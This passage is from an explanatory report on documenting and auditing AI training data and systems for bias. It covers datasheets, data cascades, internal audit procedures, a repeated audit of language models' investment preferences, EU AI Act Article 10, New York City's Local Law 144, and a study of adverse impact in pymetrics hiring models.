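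The website's design made a large difference to what the dataset pages documented. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, 92% of the pages linked to papers or systems that used the data. All of the pages on the UCI repository did, and none did on the other two sites. Rondina and colleagues conclude that people tend to supply the information a site has standard fields for, so a repository could improve its records by adding a field for collection dates.

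Model cards have similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 of them on Hugging Face. More than 90% described the model's architecture and about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used software to extract information about roughly 98,000 models and found named datasets for 39% and technical limitations for 17%.

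Language models can now draft these documents, but they can't supply facts that nobody recorded. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found that many more sections stayed empty when the model had no research paper to draw on. Automation may also remove an intended benefit. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), the designers of datasheets wanted people to write them by hand because the work might lead the writers to reconsider how they collect and share data.

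Records can be complete without affecting developers' decisions, so counting filled-in fields doesn't show whether they have an effect. A direct test would give some developers a dataset with its datasheet and others the dataset alone, then compare what they built. Interviews provide weaker evidence that records affect decisions.

### Data cascades

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who built AI for uses such as health care, credit and wildlife protection in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. The researchers use the term *data cascade* for a fault in the data that causes a series of later problems. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project. Some cascades took two or three years to surface.

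Poor documentation had set off cascades for 21% of them. One robotics team lost four months of medical data because collaborators changed the format and nobody had recorded enough about it. A team studying fish farming kept field notes so detailed that they included the time of a lunch break. That entry later helped the team diagnose a fault and keep a large part of a dataset that would have been hard to collect again.

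Other causes were more common. More than half of the people interviewed had trained models on clean data that did not resemble the conditions in which the models were used, and 43% lacked knowledge of the subject. In one project, a model predicted where poachers would strike, and rangers disputed the locations. Most past attacks turned out to be missing from the data, so following the model could have drawn patrols away from places that needed them.

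These figures come from people's memories of their own projects, and the researchers found some of these people through personal contacts, so the rates may not apply to AI development in general. The examples still support starting review early, since most cascades began before anyone trained a model and people usually noticed them later, during testing or use.

### Internal review, stage by stage

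Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure for a company's own auditors to follow before a product's release. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping:** The auditors establish what the system is for, whom it could harm and which principles the company has promised to follow.
2. **Mapping:** They identify who made which decisions, interview the engineers and start a list of possible failures.
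3. **Artifact collection:** They gather the datasheet, model card and design documents, and may require the team to write any that are missing.
4. **Testing:** They try to make the system fail in the ways they listed, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection:** They compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan of repairs with the engineers.

The paper works through two invented projects. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The datasheet for its training photographs shows that about 78% of the people are 45 or younger, so the auditors have reason to test the booth on older customers. If it fails, the company can collect more photographs and retrain the model. The other project is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death,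 so the company might delay or cancel the project.

Raji and colleagues have the auditors report to the company's leaders, but do not give the auditors a veto. A company therefore has to decide for itself who can stop a project. The lender might arrange it as follows:

| Stage | Question | Evidence | Who can stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | Is repayment the right thing to predict, and whom could errors harm? | Statement of purpose, list of possible harms, customers' views | Head of lending |
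| Collection | Who is missing, and how old are the records? | Datasheet, counts for each combination of characteristics | Head of credit data |
| Labelling | Are labels wrong more often for one group? | Random sample from each group, rechecked | Head of internal audit |
| Training | Did any choice make results worse for one group? | Log of every version, with results by group | Head of modelling |
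| Release | Does every group reach the minimum set at the start? | Model card, test results with intervals | Risk committee |
| Use | Have the results or the customers changed? | Outcomes by group, complaints, staff overrides | Operations manager (suspend), risk committee (withdraw) |

Reviewers at the labelling stage should also ask what the people entering the data gain from accuracy. One founder told Sambasivan and colleagues that a health worker in India had said collecting good data made no difference to the worker's pay. At the training stage, even a routine step can introduce bias. Maghool and Ceravolo cite research in which standardising images suppressed features that mattered for certain groups.

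The power to stop a project is of little use if a manager can quietly reverse the decision. The lender should record every objection and, if it was overruled, who overruled it and why, so that a later auditor can see whether release went ahead despite a known fault.

### Reviewers who work for the company

Internal reviewers have much better access than outsiders. They can inspect training data and unfinished models, and ask an engineer why a column disappeared. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the social network's published code from outside, without access to its engineers or undisclosed settings, and lists the points where the investigation could go no further.

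Internal reviewers, however, share the company's interest in a successful product. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that an audit can become a way to protect the company's reputation. In their procedure, auditors also help write the repair plan. This makes the plan more practical, but if the same auditors check the repairs, they are partly judging their own advice.

A company can make its internal reviewers more independent by having them report to the board and by not letting the product team decide their pay or promotion. It should also decide before the audit how close two groups' results must be to pass, because Raji and colleagues don't specify this. Reviewers employed by the company still won't be fully independent, but a complete audit file lets an outsider repeat their work.

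### Retiring a dataset

When nobody can repair a dataset, its maintainer should retire it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025), which covers datasets used to test AI, describes three steps: the maintainer decides whether to correct part of the dataset or withdraw all of it, publishes a report with the reasons, and notifies users. If the developers have abandoned the dataset, a government agency, industry group or public-interest organisation could take these steps instead and keep a public list of retired datasets.

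Version numbers let users know which copy of a dataset they have. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) gives the example of Iris, a widely used table of flower measurements. Iris had been in use for years before researchers discovered that several versions with different measurements were in circulation.

Withdrawing a dataset doesn't remove existing copies. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew its Tiny Images collection after an audit described in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), but hundreds of published papers had already used it. After MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of faces, was withdrawn, researchers found 21 software projects that still used it. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four in December 2022, though a different search method may explain part of the drop. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February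 2022)* (2022) describes altered copies of withdrawn face collections, including some in which people had added masks to the faces to improve face recognition during the pandemic. Someone who downloads such a copy may not know where the pictures came from.

Models trained on a retired dataset keep working, as an older version of Stable Diffusion did after LAION withdrew the images it was trained on. A maintainer therefore needs a list of the models built from each version of the dataset, and should keep its web page online with a warning after removing the data.

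Corrections to individual documents get lost in the same way. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimated that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. In a separate test, Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of passages from EU law. The models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each passage carried its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. Putting the labels in the question made it easy, so the test doesn't establish that labels in training data would work as well.

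### One audit repeated over 13 months

A company that rents a language model from a provider, unlike a lender that builds its own, does not decide when the model changes. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long an audit result stays accurate in that situation.

Facchini gave each model a pitch for a start-up and a profile of its founder, then asked whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, only the founder's name, matching pronouns and university changed. The 36 names signalled the founder's sex and one of six origins. There were three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three others (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). One run covered all 216 combinations of name and university 25 times, which took 5,400 calls (requests to the model). Facchini ran four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026, then ran six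 models on each of six different pitches in October 2026, for a total of 248,400 calls.

In all 16 runs on the original pitch, founders from elite universities received more money on average. Across the six pitches, the preference was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini does not call the preference unfair, since education is not a protected attribute and an elite degree might help predict success. The study needed a large, consistent effect to follow over time.

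By September 2026, three of the four original models were no longer available in the same way. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service used in the first audit. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still ran under its old name. Its preference for elite founders had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, or from about €17,000 to €13,000 per founder.

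That fall alone could be due to chance, after allowing for the small number of names. But Facchini measured nine effects, including those of sex, origin and the university's country, and their overall pattern changed more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005). The wording of the prompts can't be the cause, because the saved files from the two years were identical.

The next table compares each original model with its successor. The gap is the average investment in elite founders minus the average in other founders, with refusals counted as zero.

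| Provider | Gap in original model | Gap in successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 |

The overall pattern of effects differed in all four pairs. For the elite gap alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference in how often DeepSeek funded the two kinds of founder grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the difference in the amounts it gave funded founders shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at these amounts would have reported that the gap had fallen by about two thirds, even though the total gap had more than doubled.

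The study's records do not show which model gave the 2025 responses, and Facchini tested three of the four pairs a year apart, so some of the differences may come from changes in how the providers ran the models. Facchini repeated the test only once for each 2026 model, which is not enough to measure ordinary variation between runs. Over five weeks, the preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in GPT-5.6 Sol, and it is unclear how much of this was noise.

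### A shared bias and evidence about one version

Facchini distinguishes a bias shared by a class of models from the evidence an audit collects about one of them. Models from different companies may share a bias because their developers train them on similar data. An audit measures that bias in one version of a model on one date. An investment fund that had audited Gemini 2.0 Flash could reasonably have expected Google's next model to favour elite founders as well, but it could not have determined from the old figures by how much.

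Testing many models therefore helps an auditor decide what to look for, but any figure used to approve a system has to come from the version in use. Evidence about a class of models is also a stronger reason to suspect a bias than to rule one out, because even if nine models showed no bias against women, the tenth could. A shared bias may not last either, since GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no preference for elite founders on one of the six pitches.

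An audit result can become outdated in two ways. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter. In *product drift*, requests for the same model name go to a different model or to none. For example, on 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change in its online changelog, but the model's responses did not show it.

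Facchini also examined the public documents of six companies. Their stated notice periods for retiring a standard model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model that was supposed to get six. No public contract promised that a model would stay the same, though large customers may be able to negotiate better terms.

### When to audit again

Audits at fixed intervals, such as New York City's yearly audit of hiring tools, can catch unannounced changes, but perhaps only months later. If a company had audited Gemini 3.7 Flash on 14 September 2026, its result would have been for the wrong model 24 days later, and the next audit would still have been more than 11 months away.

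Facchini recommends auditing again whenever the provider announces a retirement or redirection, or when the technical identifier returned with each response changes. A company should also audit after its own changes, such as new instructions to the model, a new threshold, a new source of data or a new group of customers. Audits triggered this way follow changes more closely, but they depend on someone noticing the changes. GPT-4.1, for example, behaved differently after a year under the same name, and no announcement explained why.

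Small, frequent tests can help detect unannounced changes. By Facchini's calculation, comparing two runs of 5,400 calls could reliably detect a change of 0.10 standard deviations in the preference for elite founders. Detecting a change three times as large takes about a ninth as many calls, so a company could run 600 calls a month and order a full audit if the result moved by 0.30. These figures assume that every call is independent, which is optimistic when the same names recur. A yearly audit would still be worthwhile because smaller changes can add up without reaching the monthly threshold.

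The lender can't retest its own model in quite this way, because it has to wait for new customers to repay or default. After any change to the software, though, it can run the same 1,000 past applicants through the model and compare the scores with the saved ones. If group B's scores have changed unintentionally, the lender can investigate before the model decides on another application.

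## Legal duties and outside auditors

The lender can choose whether to keep a datasheet or retest its model, but the law requires some organisations to check for bias. Employers in New York City that screen applicants with certain software must have an independent auditor check its results for bias every year. From December 2027, developers of hiring software for the EU market will have to check for bias in the data they use to build and test it.

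### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the training, validation and test sets behind high-risk AI systems. Providers must have suitable practices for managing these data, covering their origin, labelling and cleaning, and what they are assumed to measure. Providers must examine the data for biases likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Article 4a governs the use of sensitive data for this purpose. Providers must also identify any gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

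The datasets must be relevant and must represent the people affected well enough. They must also be as complete and free of errors as possible. What counts as enough depends on the system's intended purpose, so a tool for hiring warehouse staff in Spain needs data that suit applicants for those jobs. A provider can meet these requirements with a combination of datasets, so a shortage of women in one is acceptable if another makes up for it.

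| Fault | What Article 10 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient | Set out what the data are supposed to measure; keep errors to a minimum | Whether to compare labels with independent evidence |
| Insufficient | Assess the quantity of data; identify gaps; represent the people the system will be used on | How many records are enough |
| Outdated | Cover "updating" among the steps for preparing data; use relevant data | How old data may be, and whether to test on later years |

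The duty to state assumptions could expose deficient data that an ordinary test would miss. For example, a provider that used medical costs to represent illness would have to say so, and a reviewer could then challenge that choice.

The article covers outdated data the least. Providers must consider the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional setting where people will use the system, but the list doesn't include time. A regulator could still argue that hiring records from the 1990s are no longer relevant or representative. The article specifically covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, which could reveal that conditions have changed.

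### Later dates and missing standards

Article 10 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. They cited delays in preparing technical standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities.

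A provider can't tell from Article 10 whether 50 or 5,000 records of older women are enough. An official standard could set out an accepted way to decide, and a provider who followed it would be legally presumed to have complied. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, took on separate projects on bias and dataset quality. The July regulation describes the standards as delayed and leaves the European Commission to ensure that support is ready in time.

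A provider that lawfully released at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring model trained in 2024 and sold to private employers could therefore still be exempt in 2032, when its data would be at least eight years old. The exemption also gives the provider a reason not to redesign the model.

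Even after 2027, outsiders will not routinely check most of these datasets before release. Of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometrics, such as face recognition, may need assessment by an independent body. The provider of a hiring tool will assess its own compliance, although national authorities can investigate later.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists three main duties. An employer that uses an automated employment decision tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation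 per day.

The auditor must compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't cover lending, but if the lender's 1,000 applicants were job candidates, the auditor would report group B's impact ratio of 0.47, calculated earlier.

If a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 410 of the 700 people in group A and 90 of the 300 in group B score above the median. The rates are 58.6% and 30%, and the ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.51.

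Both results are far below the conventional threshold of 0.8, but the law sets no pass mark. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, under the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on an audit's findings.

The calculation does not use the training data. The ratio would still be 0.47 if clerks had mislabelled a third of group B's records, if the records were 30 years old, or if only a dozen of them described people in group B. A tool with any of these faults could also have a ratio close to 1. Choosing candidates by lottery would give a ratio close to 1 too, although a lottery measures nothing about them. An employer with a low ratio therefore knows that the groups get different results, but needs a separate check of the data to find out why.

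### Who complies and who checks

Few employers published audits at first. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that only 18 of the 391 employers checked had posted one. The others had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that definition. Fisher Phillips, another law firm, describes the resulting loophole, which exempts employers whose human managers play the predominant role in decisions.

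The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls reviewers made to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in the 32 published audits it examined, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own written procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

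The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and an analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement should lead to more audits and fewer mistakes in them, but a correctly calculated ratio can still hide a problem.

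### Fair on average, unfair by job

Suppose one company's software screens applicants for two jobs.

| Job | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 120 of 200 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.20 |
| Both together | 170 of 300 (57%) | 160 of 300 (53%) | 0.94 |

An auditor who pooled the applications would report a ratio of 0.94, although the finance tool's ratio is well below 0.8. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in real hiring decisions, using records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for other employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

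Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. On average, pymetrics recommended 58% of the applicants for a position, and employers typically rejected the rest. The model therefore measured how closely applicants resembled existing staff, which is not the same as their ability to do the job. If an employer had hired its staff unfairly, the model could learn to repeat the pattern.

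Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from black people. The lowest impact ratio was 0.525/0.583, or 0.90, so every group passed.

The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance, which they judged with this statistic:

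z = (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)/√[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>A</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>B</sub>)]

In this formula, *s* is a group's selection rate, *n* is its number of applicants and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. A *z* of 1.96 or more is significant at the 5% level. For the invented finance job, *z* is 0.20/0.061, or 3.3. The researchers also applied a Benjamini–Hochberg correction because they tested many positions.

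| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These figures cover only positions where at least 30 applicants from the group had stated their race. About 60% of applicants had no race on record, so the study may have missed other affected positions. Pooling similar jobs hid the problem in every occupational group except architecture and engineering.

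In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers examined seven of the company's models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. A model can satisfy such a constraint during development and still produce a gap among real applicants, who may differ from the people in the development data. Bommasani and colleagues did not establish whether that difference caused the gap in this case.

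Their results are directly relevant to Local Law 144. In the city's official example, a vendor gives an auditor data from several employers, and the auditor appears to merge them before calculating the ratios. An auditor who followed this example could correctly report a ratio of 0.90 and miss every position with adverse impact. But the study's data end before the city began enforcing the law, so they don't show that these tools passed a New York audit.

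Adverse impact does not prove illegal discrimination. US employers can defend a practice that serves a business need, and the researchers had no measure of how well the recommended people did their jobs. They studied only one vendor, whose games differ from software that reads CVs.

An audit of a single employer would also miss people whom the same vendor's models reject everywhere. Of the applicants who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than if each decision had been independent. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 under independent decisions.

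### Colorado and federal policy

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, but it replaced that law in May 2026, before the original took effect. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the required impact assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

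Developers will still have to tell the organisations that use their tools about known limitations and, as far as they know them, the categories of training data. For the lender's model, the category might be "past loan records", which wouldn't reveal that the file has only 20 people aged 60 and over from the west, or that clerks entered the labels by hand. People who get an unfavourable decision can ask the organisation to correct errors in their own data and request a human review where commercially reasonable. Correcting a person's record can change their result, but it doesn't fix the data used to train the model.

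The law largely exempts hospitals and insurers covered by the US health privacy law (HIPAA), as well as most uses of medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. Most of its requirements would therefore probably not apply to the algorithm that used patients' costs to represent illness.

Federal policy has moved away from this kind of test. Several agencies warned in the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) that unrepresentative datasets, historical bias and other errors in data could lead to unlawful discrimination. The following year, President Trump challenged *disparate-impact liability* in Executive Order 14281. Under this principle, a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results even if nobody intended them. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that federal officials argued in a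 June 2026 memo that enforcing the principle contradicts Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination.

Applicants can still go to court. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a black job seeker says he was turned down for more than 100 positions at companies using Workday's screening software, and alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports that the judge ruled the law can treat Workday as an employer because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves. A vendor may therefore have a legal reason to examine its data even where no regulator requires it to.

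### From a passed audit to a fair system

An employer whose tool has a ratio above 0.8 may tell applicants that the tool is fair. That conclusion depends on several premises:

1. The audit measured every kind of unfairness that matters, for every group the tool could harm.
2. The audit's data reflect how the tool treats applicants for each job.
3. The auditor had enough access to find any serious problem.
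4. The auditor would report a problem even if the client disliked the result.
5. The tool is trying to achieve something fair in the first place.

A Local Law 144 audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it couldn't test the claims about age and disability in the Workday case. It also doesn't compare error rates, which can differ even when selection rates are equal. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list the range of groups covered and the reliability of the data among the law's problems. They work for Eticas, a company that sells audit software, so they know the process well but have a financial interest in broader audits.

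The pymetrics study is strong evidence that pooled data may not reflect each job. An auditor can fix this relatively easily by using the same records to calculate a ratio for every position. Results for small positions will often be inconclusive, and the auditor should say so instead of merging them into a reassuring average.

Access can be hard for auditors to secure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules leave auditors to settle how they access the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether to test the tool alone or the whole hiring process. An auditor who receives only a table of selection results can calculate the required ratios, but can't check the labels, the dates of the training data or whether the vendor left out some applicants.

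Public inspectors with legal powers may see more. The British police inspectorate mentioned earlier found bias in a face recognition algorithm, and it also found that some investigators misunderstood the matches, which the software's scores could not have shown. But inspectors still have to know that a system exists. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use.

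Auditors have a financial reason to be lenient. The law requires an independent auditor, but the employer or vendor can choose and pay the firm, which may lose next year's contract if it reports embarrassing results. The problems the Comptroller found in published audits don't prove that payment makes auditors lenient, because carelessness or unclear rules could also explain them. A regulator could reduce the conflict by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on the companies that use these tools. A contract can also protect the findings. Under its agreement with Bommasani's team, pymetrics could not edit, restrict or veto the research.

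Ragnedda and Ruiu argue in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026) that even an auditor with full access and no conflict of interest may never question the tool's objective. If a hospital has already decided to predict cost, an auditor can confirm that the model predicts it accurately for every group and so make an unequal policy seem legitimate. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this "bias laundering" and want audits to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains from it or bears its errors, and who can contest its decisions.

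An auditor can check whether an organisation considered alternatives to predicting cost, and whether patients can challenge the result. Deciding how to share out scarce care also requires value judgements, which auditors have no special authority to make. But they can state the objective plainly in their report so that patients, staff or elected officials can dispute it. Article 10 partly supports this by requiring providers to address what their data are supposed to measure, though it doesn't give the people affected a say in the choice of objective.

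### The case for auditing anyway

These objections make a good audit result weaker evidence that a system is fair, but they matter less when audits are used to find faults. A ratio of 0.47 doesn't prove discrimination, but it gives an employer, a regulator or a court a specific gap to investigate. In US law, evidence of adverse impact can be enough to begin an investigation even when nobody has shown that the rejected applicants were better qualified.

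Publishing an audit also lets other people check the auditor's work. Because employers had published their audits, the Comptroller's staff could find problems that the city had missed. Facial analysis companies improved their products after Buolamwini and Gebru published the products' error rates, although the evidence that publicity caused the improvement is limited. Without an audit, applicants and regulators would have only the vendor's assurances.

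Auditors can also do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) treats a review of the organisation's governance and its assessment of risks as prerequisites for a rigorous comparison of selection rates. An employer could also ask for a ratio for each position and a check of the training data's labels and dates. This would cost more, and a small employer might reasonably rely on its vendor for much of the work. The vendor could do this work once for each model and share the results with all its clients, provided each client still checked how the tool treated its own applicants.

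The strongest argument for making audits compulsory is that voluntary ones can discourage openness. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may lead other vendors to stop sharing data or recording applicants' race. They propose that legislators consider a right of access for researchers, like the one the EU's Digital Services Act created for very large online platforms. Vendors could then no longer avoid scrutiny by refusing to cooperate, and companies that shared their data would not be the only ones to face criticism.
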